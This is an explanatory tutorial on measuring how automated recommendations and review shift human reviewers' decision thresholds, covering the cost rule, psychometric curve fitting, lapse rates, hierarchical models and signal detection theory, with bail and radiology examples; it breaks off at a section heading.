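# Measuring How Automation Changes Human Reviewers' Decision Thresholds

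## What a decision threshold is and how automation can move it

A decision threshold is the level of risk at which a reviewer switches from accepting cases to rejecting them. Bail judges, loan officers, radiologists and tennis line judges all use one, though few could state it as a number. Many now get advice from an automated system or work with one that can overturn their decisions, and this may change how much risk they are willing to accept. Analysts can't observe a threshold directly, so they have to infer it from decisions, and the same decisions usually fit several explanations.

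McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, describes an ordinary case from August 2018. Judge Megan Thornton of Fayette County, Kentucky, had to decide whether to require money bail from a man arrested on drug, gun and traffic charges or release him to await trial at home. She set bail at $7,500, which he could not pay, and he spent the next 83 days in jail.

The reviewer, here the judge, is the person who accepts or rejects each case. Accepting means releasing the defendant without money bail, and rejecting means requiring it. A case is bad if the reviewer should reject it and good if she should accept it, judged by the outcome or by a known right answer. In bail, a bad case is a defendant who would miss court or commit a new offence if released. The base rate is the share of all cases that are bad, and the case mix is the distribution of risk among the cases that reach the reviewer.

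Automation can enter this decision as a risk score, which uses recorded facts to estimate the probability that a case is bad, or as a recommendation to accept or reject. People tend to confuse the two. Albright (2025) points out in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* that turning a prediction into a recommendation requires a value judgement, so the same scores can support many different recommendations. Kentucky advised lenient bail for every defendant who scored below 14 points, but it could have used the same predictions with a cut-off of 2. In automated review, a system checks the person's decision afterwards and may reverse it, as ball-tracking cameras do with a line call.

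### The cost rule

Suppose the reviewer believes that a case is bad with probability p. Let L_A be the cost to her of accepting a bad case, let L_R be the cost of rejecting a good one, and let correct decisions cost nothing. Accepting goes wrong only if the case is bad, so its expected cost is p × L_A. Rejecting goes wrong only if the case is good, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × L_R. A reviewer who wants the lower expected cost rejects when

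p × L_A > (1 − p) × L_R

At the point of indifference the two sides are equal. Collecting the terms in p gives p × (L_A + L_R) = L_R, and therefore

p* = L_R / (L_R + L_A)

The risk threshold p* is the probability of a bad case at which the reviewer is indifferent between accepting and rejecting. If accepting a bad case costs 9 and rejecting a good one costs 1, the threshold is 1/10, and she rejects any case she thinks has more than a 10% chance of being bad. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so costs of 900 and 100 give the same result.

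Doctors know the formula as the threshold model of Pauker and Kassirer. In *The threshold model revisited* (2018), Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues write it as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating one who does not. A doctor should treat when the probability of disease is above that level. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026), a paper on allocating donor kidneys, uses 1/(1 + β), where β is the weight given to one error relative to the other. Its values of β range from 0.1 to 9, which lowers the threshold from 91% to 10%.

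The rule assumes that the costs do not change with p and that the reviewer cannot delay the decision to gather more information. Djulbegovic and colleagues add that the thresholds doctors use often differ greatly from the calculated ones. This is a problem when the rule is used to advise doctors, but it matters less for measurement, where the analyst uses the rule to infer relative costs from a reviewer's observed threshold. A reviewer with a threshold of 10% behaves as if a bad acceptance were (1 − 0.10)/0.10 = 9 times as costly as a bad rejection, even if she would give a different ratio when asked.

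The losses in the rule are the reviewer's own, and they include blame, so a recommendation can move her threshold without giving her new information about the case. In Albright's model, a judge who releases someone on the legislature's advice can blame the legislature if the release goes badly. Suppose a recommendation to accept halves the blame for a bad acceptance, so that L_A falls from 9 to 4.5. The threshold becomes 1/5.5, or about 18%. The judge now releases defendants with a risk between 10% and 18%, although nobody has revised the estimate of their risk. As the threshold rises, the first defendants to benefit are the marginal ones, whose risk is so close to it that a small change in leniency reverses the decision.

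McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, start from a penalty instead of a discount. In their model a mistake costs the reviewer extra if she made it against the recommendation. Write D_R for the extra cost of wrongly rejecting after advice to accept, and D_A for the extra cost of wrongly accepting after advice to reject. The reviewer then has two thresholds:

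After advice to accept: (L_R + D_R) / (L_R + D_R + L_A)

After advice to reject: L_R / (L_R + L_A + D_A)

If the costs stay at 9 and 1 but any mistake against the advice costs double, the thresholds are 2/11, or 18%, and 1/19, or about 5%. The first is the same 18% as before, because doubling one cost has the same effect on the ratio as halving the other. A measured threshold therefore cannot show whether the recommendation lowered the cost of mistakes for reviewers who followed it or raised it for those who did not.

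Albright notes that mistakes have worse consequences for decision-makers when an AI system can publicly overrule them. This moves the decision threshold only if the consequences of one kind of mistake worsen by a larger proportion than those of the other.

### Four reasons for a changed rejection rate

Suppose a court adopts a recommendation tool and the share of defendants its judges reject falls from 40% to 20%. A moved threshold would explain the drop, but so would new information about the cases, a change in the judges' attention or skill, or a change in the mix of cases.

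An example from McLaughlin and Spiess shows that new information can greatly change a reviewer's decisions while her threshold stays fixed. The reviewer and the machine each receive a number drawn independently and evenly between 0 and 1, and a case is bad when the two numbers add up to 1 or more. A reviewer working alone who sees 0.10 therefore faces a 10% chance of a bad case. If accepting a bad case is nine times as bad as rejecting a good one, she accepts cases up to 0.10 and rejects the other 90%. Suppose the machine recommends acceptance whenever its own number is 0.5 or less. She can then accept cases up to 0.55 when it recommends acceptance, but only up to 0.05 when it recommends rejection. Her overall rejection rate drops from 90% to 70%. Her risk threshold is 10% throughout, but she is better informed about which cases fall below it.

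Evidence from radiology suggests that a reviewer's attention and skill can affect how often they reject, not only how many mistakes they make. Microeconomic Insights' *The role of diagnostic skill* summarises a study by David Chan, Matthew Gentzkow and Chuan Yu of 5.5 million chest X-rays from emergency departments of the US Veterans Health Administration. Radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia more often also missed more of it, whereas if they had differed only in caution, those who diagnosed more would have missed less. The study's explanation is that radiologists treat a missed case as 6.71 times as bad as an unnecessary diagnosis, on average, so those who read the images less well diagnose more patients to be safe. It estimates that variation in diagnosis rates would fall by 39% if all radiologists were equally skilled, and by 29% if they all had the same preferences about the two errors.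 Those percentages depend on a fitted model and on nearly random assignment of patients to radiologists, but they make it risky to infer a low threshold from a high rejection rate.

The case mix often changes at the same time as the technology. The Kentucky law that introduced bail recommendations in 2011 also required police to issue citations instead of arresting people for many misdemeanours, so Albright had to drop those offences from the data.

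Two of these causes can lead to the same rejection rate. For example, a court hears 1,000 defendants, each from a group with a 5%, 15% or 30% risk. The judge knows each defendant's group and starts with a threshold of 10%. In one scenario, her threshold rises to 18%. In the other, it stays at 10% and fewer risky defendants arrive.

| | Before | Threshold rises to 18% | Case mix changes |
|---|---|---|---|
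| Defendants at 5% risk | 600, all accepted | 600, all accepted | 800, all accepted |
| Defendants at 15% risk | 200, all rejected | 200, all accepted | 100, all rejected |
| Defendants at 30% risk | 200, all rejected | 200, all rejected | 100, all rejected |
| Rejection rate | 40% | 20% | 20% |
| Bad cases accepted | 30 | 60 | 40 |
| Good cases rejected | 310 | 140 | 155 |

The overall rate is 20% in both scenarios, so they can be distinguished only by how the judge treats the 15% group. Comparing cases of similar risk therefore rules out a change in case mix, but not a change in attention. A judge who stopped reading the files and copied a tool that advises rejection only at 30% risk would leave the same record as a judge whose threshold had risen to 18%. A judge who stopped reading and had no tool to copy would treat every defendant as average. The base rate in the original 1,000 is 12%,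 so with a threshold of 10% she would reject them all.

### Why the cause matters

When the threshold in the example rises, the judge's mistakes fall from 340 to 200, and her accuracy rises from 66% to 80%. But at the original costs of 9 and 1, the total cost of her mistakes rises from 580 to 680, because she makes 30 more of the errors that cost 9 and 170 fewer of the errors that cost 1. Whether the change is bad for the public depends on whether those costs reflect the public's interests or the judge's own. If she set the higher cost at 9 mostly because she feared a bad headline, and the true cost is 4.5, the same change lowers the total from 445 to 410, and the recommendation has corrected a judge who was too strict.

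Accuracy can also stay the same while the kinds of errors change. The hit rate is the share of bad cases that a reviewer rejects, and the false-alarm rate is the share of good cases that she rejects. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, gives the example of a person picking out previously seen faces from an equal number of new ones, who says yes to 98% of the old faces (the hit rate) and 50% of the new ones (the false-alarm rate), and so gets 74% right. Someone with rates of 50% and 2% would also get 74% right, but would mostly miss old faces instead of mistaking new ones for old. The two are equally good at telling old faces from new. Psychologists call that ability sensitivity (d'), and they call the amount of evidence a person needs before saying yes, or in this setting before rejecting, the criterion (c). A negative criterion means the reviewer leans toward rejecting.

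Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, found a shift of this kind in a randomised experiment with 290 people. Participants judged whether a given theme was present among 16 words. Some worked alone, and others had simulated AI advice that was right 70% of the time. In the three versions that included a recommendation, the criterion was 0.19 to 0.34 lower than in the control group, meaning that participants needed less evidence to declare a theme present. A version that let people explore the evidence without a recommendation showed no significant shift. Neither accuracy nor sensitivity differed significantly between the groups, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the shift. The participants were lay people who each solved 20 word puzzles with nothing at stake, conditions very different from those in a courtroom or a reading room.

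The remedy also depends on the cause. If concern about blame has moved the threshold, somebody has to decide how much weight each of the two errors should get. If reviewers are paying less attention, a new threshold may do harm. In simulations reported in Microeconomic Insights, holding all radiologists to one fixed threshold made outcomes worse, while raising the skill of the weakest quarter reduced both kinds of error. If only the case mix has changed, the reviewers need no correction.

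### What different data can show

How well an analyst can separate these causes depends mostly on the data. If every case has a risk score, the analyst can plot the chance of rejection against the score. The curve's crossing point is the score at which the reviewer rejects half of the cases, and its slope is how steeply the chance of rejection rises with the score. The crossing point equals the risk threshold only under further assumptions, mainly that the score matches the risk the reviewer sees.

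Researchers can learn more from reviewers' decisions when they know the right answers, provided that the test includes both good and bad cases. Wixted illustrates why with a memory test that shows only faces the participant has already seen. A person with no memory who answers yes every time would score 100%.

Most real decisions have selective labels, meaning that the outcome is visible only for cases decided one way. A lender learns whether the people who got loans repaid them, but not whether the people it turned away would have. McKay observes that this imbalance may itself make reviewers harsher, since only a lenient mistake can later embarrass them. In some settings there is no outcome data at all, as when a supervisor approves or blocks an AI agent's proposed actions and nobody later checks which ones would have done harm.

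| Data in hand | What an analyst can estimate | What stays hidden without further assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| A risk score for each case | The crossing point and the slope, and whether either has changed among cases with the same recorded risk | Whether the crossing point is the risk threshold; whether a shift came from new costs or from information outside the score |
| Known right answers, for both good and bad cases | The hit rate and false-alarm rate, and from them sensitivity and criterion separately | Why the criterion moved; whether reviewers behave the same way outside the test |
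| Outcomes for accepted cases only | The share of accepted cases that turn out bad; with near-random assignment of cases to reviewers, also the risk of marginal cases | How many rejected cases were good, and therefore the hit rate and false-alarm rate |
| No outcomes | How often reviewers reject, and how far a recommendation changes that if chance decides who sees it | Whether decisions got better or worse; the level of risk at which reviewers switch |

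## Estimating the threshold from decisions and a risk score

If every case has a risk score, an analyst can estimate a reviewer's crossing point without knowing how the cases turned out. The method comes from psychophysics, the branch of psychology that studies how people judge physical quantities. In a typical experiment, a person compares many pairs of sounds and says whether the second lasted longer. The experimenter then plots how often the person answers "longer" against the difference in length, and the points usually form an S-shaped curve. For a reviewer, the risk score replaces the difference in length, and a rejection replaces the answer "longer".

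### The logistic curve

A common choice for the curve is the logistic function:

P(reject | r) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(logit r − logit τ)))

Here r is the risk score, and logit r is its log-odds, ln(r / (1 − r)), which is 0 for a risk of 50% and about −2.2 for a risk of 10%. The exponent is zero at the crossing point, τ, and a is the slope.

Statistical software fits the same curve by logistic regression, in the form

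log-odds of rejection = b + a × logit r

where b is the intercept. The log-odds of rejection are zero when the reviewer rejects half of the cases, so

logit τ = −b / a

Suppose a bail judge's decisions give an intercept of 3.0 and a slope of 2. Then logit τ is −1.5, and her threshold τ is 1/(1 + e^1.5), or 18%. She rejects 25% of defendants who score 11% and 75% of those who score 28%. If the slope were 3 and the threshold the same, she would reject 25% of defendants who score 13% and 75% of those who score 24%.

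Researchers have also used this ratio outside the study of perception. *Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions* (2020) applies it to people who decided whether an intervention was worth making, and compares their crossing points with the rule that would have earned them the most on average. That comparison needs known payoffs, which an experimenter can set but a court cannot. *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* (2026) uses the ratio to find the average rating at which a paper has an even chance of acceptance at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. That crossing point can show which topics face a higher bar, but the cost rule cannot convert it into a ratio of costs because a rating is not a probability.

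### How a recommendation can change the curve

To find out whether a recommendation has changed the curve, the analyst adds two terms to the regression:

log-odds of rejection = b + a × logit r + M × (d_b + d_a × logit r)

M is 1 for cases the judge decides with the recommendation and 0 for the others. The term d_b is the change in the intercept, and d_a is the change in the slope. With the recommendation, logit τ becomes −(b + d_b)/(a + d_a).

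Take the judge with an intercept of 3.0 and a slope of 2, and consider two effects the recommendation might have.

| | Intercept | Slope | Crossing point | Rejected at 10% risk | Rejected at 30% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recommendation | 3.0 | 2 | 18% | 20% | 79% |
| Crossing point moves | 2.2 | 2 | 25% | 10% | 62% |
| Slope steepens | 4.5 | 3 | 18% | 11% | 88% |

The two effects look almost the same among defendants with a 10% risk, because both cut rejections by about half. The difference shows only among riskier defendants. The intercept is misleading by itself because it describes a case with a 50% risk, far from this judge's crossing point. In the last row, the intercept rises by 1.5 although the crossing point does not change.

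An analyst will misread the last row if they hold the slope at 2 and let the recommendation change only the intercept. If all the defendants had a 10% risk, the fall in rejections from 20% to 11% would look like a rise in the crossing point from 18% to 24%. If they all had a 30% risk, the rise in rejections from 79% to 88% would look like a fall in the crossing point from 18% to 14%. The same change in behaviour would make the judge seem more lenient in a court with low-risk defendants and stricter in a court with high-risk defendants. The regression therefore has to let the recommendation change both the intercept and the slope, and the data have to include cases on both sides of the crossing point.

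### The margin of error

The crossing point is a ratio of two estimates, so its standard error depends on the errors in both and on how they move together. The delta method approximates the ratio by a straight line near the estimate, which gives

Var(logit τ) ≈ [Var(b) + (logit τ)² × Var(a) + 2 × logit τ × Cov(a, b)] / a²

Suppose the judge's estimated intercept and slope have standard errors of 0.30 and 0.18 and a covariance of 0.05. The variance of the estimate of logit τ is then (0.09 + 2.25 × 0.0324 − 3 × 0.05)/4, or about 0.0032, and its standard error is 0.057. A 95% interval for logit τ runs from −1.61 to −1.39, which corresponds to a crossing point between 17% and 20%. Leaving out the covariance would widen that range to between 13% and 25%. This matters when working from published tables, which often give the two standard errors without the covariance.

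The delta method assumes that the estimates follow a normal distribution. According to CRAN's *Package {MixedPsy}*, the manual for an R package, this can produce the wrong variance, and a bootstrap is slower but more reliable. In a bootstrap, the analyst draws a new sample from the data, refits the curve, records the crossing point and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the recorded points form the interval. Wichmann and Hill's *The psychometric function II* uses a parametric version, which simulates new decisions from the fitted curve instead of resampling the old ones. If a few reviewers made all the decisions, the analyst should resample reviewers and keep each one's decisions together, because one person's decisions resemble each other.

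A bootstrap cannot fix the estimate when a reviewer almost always accepts or almost always rejects. The software will still report a crossing point, but it may lie far outside the data. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion*, had this problem when they asked language models whether using a given tool was wise in a given situation. In 9 of the 21 models with the best-determined curves, the share of yes answers never reached one half, so the crossing point came from extending the curve beyond the observed answers. They therefore interpreted only the crossing point's sign and its rank among the models.

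Other researchers drop the implausible values. *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* fits only topics with at least 80 papers and discards any crossing point outside the range from 3.0 to 8.5 on a ten-point scale. These filters keep 278 of 322 topics. *Confirmation of interpersonal expectations is intrinsically rewarding*, a psychology paper, excludes participants who chose one of the options so rarely that their crossing points lie far outside the possible range. These exclusions remove the people with the strongest leanings, so if a recommendation made some judges accept nearly everyone, a filter of this kind would drop the judges whom the recommendation had affected most.

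### Probit curves and careless decisions

The main alternative to the logistic curve is the probit, which uses the cumulative normal distribution instead. The crossing point is still −b/a on the log-odds scale, but the intercept and slope are both smaller by a factor of roughly 1.7. Moscatelli, Mezzetti and Lacquaniti (2012), in *Modeling psychophysical data at the population-level*, note that data rarely show which curve fits better. The logit is easier to compute, and the probit connects more directly to signal detection theory, the source of d' and c.

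The logistic and probit curves differ mainly at the extremes. For a defendant with a 2% risk, the judge's logistic curve predicts rejection 0.8% of the time, and the matching probit curve predicts it 0.2% of the time. A few odd rejections of very safe defendants will therefore distort a probit fit more.

Neither curve allows for a reviewer who sometimes presses the wrong button or decides without reading the file. Psychologists call such errors lapses, and they add two terms for them:

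P(reject | r) = γ + (1 − γ − λ) × F(r)

F(r) is the logistic or probit curve, γ is the share of even the safest cases that the reviewer rejects, and λ is the share of even the riskiest cases that she accepts. Wichmann and Hill (2000), in *The psychometric function I*, give an example in which an observer blinks on the last of 300 trials of a visual detection task, at the easiest level, and guesses wrong. That one error cuts the fitted slope from 1.045 to 0.560. When they let the lapse rate vary between 0 and 6%, the slope returns to 1.062.

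Lapses also matter because automation may cause them. Suppose the judge with a crossing point of 18% begins to accept one defendant in ten without opening the file. Her λ is now 0.10, and the score at which she rejects half of defendants is now 20%. The midpoint of F, which describes only the cases she reads, remains at 18%. An analyst who fits no lapse rate would conclude that she had become slightly more lenient and that her slope had flattened.

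Ordinary regression fixes the ends of the curve at 0 and 1, so the extra terms require a different fitting method (Balestrucci, Mezzetti and colleagues, 2025, *Modeling Psychophysical Data in R*). The extra terms also require cases at the extremes of the scale, because the data otherwise contain almost no information about lapses, according to the documentation of Palamedes Toolbox, a software package for fitting such curves. In *The Psychometric Function and the Lapse Rate*, Prins questions Wichmann and Hill's claim that estimating the lapse rate instead of fixing it leaves the other estimates nearly unbiased regardless of which cases the data include.

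A person with poor sensitivity will get some of the easiest test cases wrong even without lapsing, so *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration* counts errors as lapses only if they persist however strong the evidence becomes. *Trial-history biases in evidence accumulation can give rise to apparent lapses* argues from simulations and experiments with rats that a habit of repeating or reversing the previous decision can also look like lapses. If the order of the cases is known, an analyst can check for this by adding the reviewer's previous decision to the regression.

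### When reviewers have information the score leaves out

A risk score uses recorded facts, but a judge also sees the defendant and may notice, for example, that his employer has come to court to vouch for him. Because of this private information, the crossing point can differ from her risk threshold even if she applies that threshold perfectly.

Suppose that among defendants with a score of r, 75% have a true risk of 0.6r and 25% have a true risk of 2.2r. The score is right on average, since 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 2.2 = 1. The judge can tell the two groups apart, and she rejects anyone whose true risk is above 20%. She therefore rejects the riskier group at scores above 9%, where 2.2r passes 20%, and the safer group at scores above 33%, where 0.6r does. Her rejection rate is zero up to a score of 9%, 25% from there to 33%, and 100% beyond. Because the rate passes one half at 33%, her threshold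 appears to be 33% when it is actually 20%.

The gap arises because a calibrated score gives the average risk at each score, but the crossing point depends on the median. Here the typical defendant is safer than his score suggests, and a minority are much more dangerous. The bias changes direction if the pattern is reversed, so if 75% of defendants had a risk of 1.2r and 25% had 0.4r, the same judge would cross at 17%. A logistic curve would also smooth out these steps, so its crossing point would depend partly on where most of the scores lie.

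Now suppose the court shows the judge the score, and she stops looking for anything else. She rejects everyone who scores above 20%. Her threshold has not moved, but her crossing point falls from 33% to 20%, which makes her look much stricter. The curve also becomes steeper. This may mean that she is using different information, but a more attentive judge would also have a steeper curve.

Random assignment of cases makes the defendants comparable with and without the score, but the judge may still use what she sees differently when she has the score. Adding facts from the case file to the score reduces this problem, but only for recorded information.

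The judge's own estimate of the risk may also be wrong. If she overestimates the odds of a bad case twofold, she treats a score of 18% as a risk of 31%. A crossing point of 18% is then equally consistent with a threshold of 18% and accurate beliefs, or a threshold of 31% and an overestimated risk. To distinguish between the two, the analyst would have to ask her for probabilities as well as decisions.

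### Miscalibrated and circular scores

A score is calibrated if, among cases with a score of 18%, about 18% turn out bad. If the score instead doubles the true odds, a score of 18% corresponds to a true risk of 10%, so a judge who starts detaining people at a score of 18% has a true threshold of 10%. An analyst who took the score at face value would infer from the cost rule that the judge weighs a bad release 4.5 times as heavily as a needless detention, when the right figure is 9.

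A miscalibrated score distorts changes in the crossing point less than it distorts the crossing point's level. If the score doubles the true odds both with and without the recommendation, a rise from 18% to 25% on the score corresponds to a rise from 10% to 14% in true risk, but the change in log-odds is 0.4 on either scale. If the vendor updates the score when the court introduces the recommendation, the crossing point could move without any change in the judge's threshold, so the analyst should use one fixed version of the score to rate the cases from both periods.

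Calibration is hard to check when outcomes exist only for accepted cases. In the example with two hidden groups, the judge accepts only the safer group among defendants with a score of 20%, and 12% of those accepted have bad outcomes. The score would therefore appear to overstate risk, even though it is correct for the two groups combined. Adjusting it to match those outcomes would make it understate the combined risk.

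The crossing point can also mislead if the analyst uses the same score that the judge sees on her screen. Suppose the screen marks defendants above 25% in red and she follows the colour. Her crossing point will be 25% and her slope very steep, but the analyst will only have recovered the software designer's cut-off. Any error in the score also passes into her decisions, so they will fit a bad score as closely as a good one. The change in rejections at each score is still a real effect of the display, but the new crossing point is not evidence of how much risk she would accept.

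A remedy is to measure risk in both conditions with a separate score that the judge never sees, preferably one built from different data. That score will not match the displayed one exactly, which will flatten her curve somewhat. The analyst should also check what the score predicts. If its designers trained it on past rejections instead of outcomes, it estimates the chance that a judge will reject, and a typical judge's curve will cross at 50% whatever her actual threshold is.

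Dong and colleagues avoided this circularity by calculating their score from a written rule. Each question described a state, such as a very dry room, and a tool, such as a humidifier, and the score was how much closer the tool would bring the room to normal. Language models supplied the tools' properties, some of which could be wrong, so the researchers altered the properties and refitted the curves. The ranking of the models stayed the same even when a quarter of the correct answers changed. An analyst can run a similar check on a risk score by adding errors of a plausible size and checking whether the estimated shift remains.

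### Reviewers with different thresholds

Courts usually have several judges, and combining their decisions in one regression flattens the curve. Suppose each judge has a probit curve with a slope of a, and their crossing points vary normally on the log-odds scale with a standard deviation of s. The slope of the combined curve is

a / √(1 + a²s²)

Suppose each judge has a slope of 2, and their thresholds average −1.5 with s = 0.5, so that about two thirds of the judges have thresholds between 12% and 27%. The combined slope is 2/√2, or about 1.4. From this, an analyst would conclude that the judges respond weakly to risk, although each of them responds strongly and only their thresholds differ.

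If a recommendation brought all the judges to the same crossing point, the combined slope would rise from 1.4 to 2. An analyst could mistake this rise for an improvement in each judge's attention or skill, when the judges had only come to agree more. The combined crossing point is also unreliable if the strict judges hear a different range of cases from the lenient ones.

Pooling also gives the wrong margin of error. Moscatelli and colleagues explain that an ordinary regression treats differences between people the same way as variation within one person's answers, which tends to make the standard errors invalid. Fitting each person separately and averaging the results avoids this, but it gives someone with 20 decisions the same weight as someone with 2,000 and ignores how uncertain each estimate is.

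A hierarchical model fits all the judges together while allowing each her own curve. Using h for the condition, with or without the recommendation, the model for judge j is

log-odds of rejection = a_jh × (logit r − t_jh)

where t_jh is her crossing point on the log-odds scale. The model assumes that these crossing points follow a normal distribution with mean T_h and standard deviation s_h, and it treats the slopes in the same way. The difference between the two values of T is the shift for a typical judge. The difference between the two values of s shows whether the judges have come to agree more, and the average of the slopes shows whether each judge has become more responsive to risk.

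Mezzetti, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian hierarchical models and prior elicitation for fitting psychometric functions*, write the model in almost this form, with a probit curve. They fit it to data from nine people who judged the speed of a moving surface by touch, with and without a distracting vibration. Each person made 560 judgements, spread evenly over seven speeds and the two conditions. The crossing point is a parameter in their model, so the fit gives its margin of error directly, without the delta method.

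The model also pulls the estimate for a judge with few decisions toward the group average, which helps with the implausible crossing points that other researchers discard. However, it assumes a shape for the distribution across judges. If half the judges ignored the recommendation and half copied it, the center of a normal distribution would not match any actual judge. A plot of the individual estimates should show such a split if each judge has enough cases.

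### Noisy choices or a fixed cut-off

Even a single judge's curve rises gradually, and the reason affects what the slope means. In what economists call a structural logit, the judge weighs the expected costs of the two errors, but random influences such as mood or miscalculation disturb the comparison. Rejecting saves her p × L_A − (1 − p) × L_R, which equals (L_A + L_R) × (p − p*). If σ is the size of the random influences, then

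P(reject) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(L_A + L_R)(p − p*) / σ))

Noise affects decisions most near the threshold, where the two options have nearly the same expected loss, and hardly at all for a defendant who is plainly safe. Unlike the threshold, the slope depends on the total size of the losses from the two kinds of error, relative to the noise.

The rival reading is that the judge applies a fixed cut-off exactly, except in a constant share of cases, where she guesses. Mu, Rawat and colleagues (2025) compare the two models in *Who is More Bayesian*, using experiments in which students saw a sample of balls and named the bingo cage it came from. The students knew what each cage held and how likely each was to be used, so the researchers could calculate the exact probability that a sample came from each cage. Mu and colleagues reject the fixed cut-off model, which El-Gamal and Grether proposed in 1995,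 partly because people should guess more on hard cases than on easy ones. They also object that its cut-offs apply only to the conditions of one experiment. They report that their structural logit fits the human choices better than earlier models do.

That result may not carry over to every reviewer. Dong and colleagues found that a simple step predicted language models' answers to new questions as well as a logistic curve did. The models responded to whether a tool would help but not to how much it would help. Mu and colleagues also point out that a choice can look random to the analyst because the person had information the analyst lacked. So a judge who applies a sharp cut-off but has private information would produce a gradual curve even without noise.

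Showing a judge the same file twice, far enough apart that she does not recognise it, would help distinguish these explanations. The table compares three judges: the noisy judge from the earlier example, with a crossing point of 18% and a slope of 2; one who has a cut-off at 18% but guesses on one case in five; and one who has a sharp cut-off and private information in the file.

| | Rejected at 2% risk | Rejected at 10% risk | Same decision twice at 10% risk | Same decision twice at 18% risk |
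|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy choice | 1% | 20% | 68% | 50% |
| Fixed cut-off with guessing | 10% | 10% | 82% | 82% |
| Sharp cut-off with private information | Depends on the information | Depends on the information | 100% | 100% |

The figures assume that the errors on the two occasions are independent. A judge who remembered the file would seem more consistent than she is.

Another test is to change how much errors matter. If the stakes of both errors double, the structural logit predicts a slope twice as steep and the same threshold, whereas a judge who guesses at a constant rate would not change. *A Costly-information Foundation for Psychometric Curves* (Zhang, 2025) makes a similar prediction from a theory in which people choose how much effort to put into telling similar cases apart. In the paper's simulation, raising the reward for a correct answer eightfold increased the fitted slope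 from 7.8 to 15.8 and cut the lapse rate at each end from 21% to 1%, while the crossing point stayed at 0.50. On this account, even lapses can be a response to incentives, so a recommendation that makes careful reading seem less worthwhile could flatten a judge's curve and increase her lapses without moving her threshold. However, the simulation rewarded both kinds of correct answer equally, and a judge who fears one error nine times as much as the other may respond differently.

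## Separating the threshold from accuracy when the right answers are known

An analyst who knows which cases were bad can use a reviewer's hit rate and false-alarm rate, without a risk score, to estimate both how well the reviewer tells bad cases from good ones and how readily she rejects. The method is signal detection theory, which psychologists first used to study perception.

A change in threshold is easy to mistake for a change in accuracy. Factory inspectors often catch fewer faulty items as their shift goes on. According to Stanislaw and Todorov's *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (1999), this is usually because they become less ready to reject items, though a manager might assume they are getting worse at seeing faults. Remedies for this reluctance would fail if the cause were eyesight or attention. Similarly, a judge's definition of reasonable doubt affects how willing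 jurors are to convict, but not how well they tell guilty defendants from innocent ones.

### Two bell curves

Suppose a radiologist reads scans and either rejects each one, which means calling the patient back for tests, or accepts it, which means sending the patient home. Each scan gives her some impression of disease, which the theory treats as a single number called the evidence. The evidence varies among both healthy and diseased scans, because some healthy scans look suspicious and some diseased ones look almost normal. The theory assumes that the evidence follows a bell curve in each group, that the two curves are equally wide, and that the curve for diseased scans has a higher average. The radiologist rejects every scan whose evidence is above a cutoff, called her criterion.

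Measure the evidence in standard deviations and put zero midway between the two curves. The good cases then have a mean of −d'/2, the bad cases have a mean of d'/2, and the criterion is at c. The hit rate H is the part of the bad-case curve above c, and the false-alarm rate F is the part of the good-case curve above c:

H = Φ(d'/2 − c)

F = Φ(−d'/2 − c)

Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. Its inverse, z, turns a share back into a position on the curve, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Applying z to both lines gives z(H) = d'/2 − c and z(F) = −d'/2 − c. Subtracting one from the other removes c, and adding them removes d':

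d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

Suppose the radiologist reads one set of scans alone and a comparable set with an automated recommendation.

| | Without recommendation | With recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 80% | 90% |
| False-alarm rate | 20% | 35% |
| z(H) | 0.84 | 1.28 |
| z(F) | −0.84 | −0.39 |
| Sensitivity (d') | 1.68 | 1.67 |
| Criterion (c) | 0 | −0.45 |

She tells diseased scans from healthy ones about as well as before, but her criterion has moved almost half a standard deviation toward rejection. Anyone comparing published values of c should check the sign, because some authors leave out the minus in the formula, as Stanislaw and Todorov point out. A study that counts acceptance as the "yes" answer will also have the opposite sign.

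Other common measures lead to different conclusions from the same four rates. The hit rate minus the false-alarm rate falls from 60% to 55%, so the radiologist has got worse by that measure. But (H − F)/(1 − F), which is meant to correct for guessing, rises from 75% to 85%, so she has improved by that one. Wixted argues that every such measure implies a theory of how people decide, even when researchers choose it to avoid theory. The correction for guessing, for example, assumes that she either detects the disease or sees nothing and guesses. Her confidence can help decide between the theories, since a person who only detects or guesses has no reason to be 70% sure of one scan and 90% sure of another.

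### The same estimates from a regression

A probit regression of rejection on the right answer gives the same two quantities. Let T be ½ for a bad case and −½ for a good one, and fit

z(P(reject)) = b + a × T

For bad cases, the right-hand side is b + a/2, which must equal d'/2 − c. For good cases, it is b − a/2, which must equal −d'/2 − c. The slope a is therefore d', and the intercept b is −c. Lawrence DeCarlo described this equivalence in 1998, and *Estimating Signal Detection Models with regression using the brms R package* (2017) is a tutorial on fitting such models. If the analyst codes T as 1 and 0 instead, the slope is still d', but the intercept becomes z(F), and c is −(b + a/2).

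To measure the effect of a recommendation, the analyst adds the same two terms as in the regression on a risk score:

z(P(reject)) = b + a × T + M × (d_b + d_a × T)

M is 1 for cases decided with the recommendation. The criterion changes by −d_b, and sensitivity changes by d_a. For the radiologist, d_b is 0.45 and d_a is −0.02.

As in the hierarchical model for risk scores, the regression can give each reviewer her own intercept and slope, so that differences between reviewers do not look like poor sensitivity. One participant in Wixted's face-recognition example has a hit rate of 98% and a false-alarm rate of 50%. If a second person had rates of 50% and 2%, each would have a d' of about 2, but their combined rates of 74% and 26% would give a d' of only 1.3. Stanislaw and Todorov advise against combining people's data before calculating the rates unless their sensitivity and criteria are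 similar.

### From the criterion to a risk threshold

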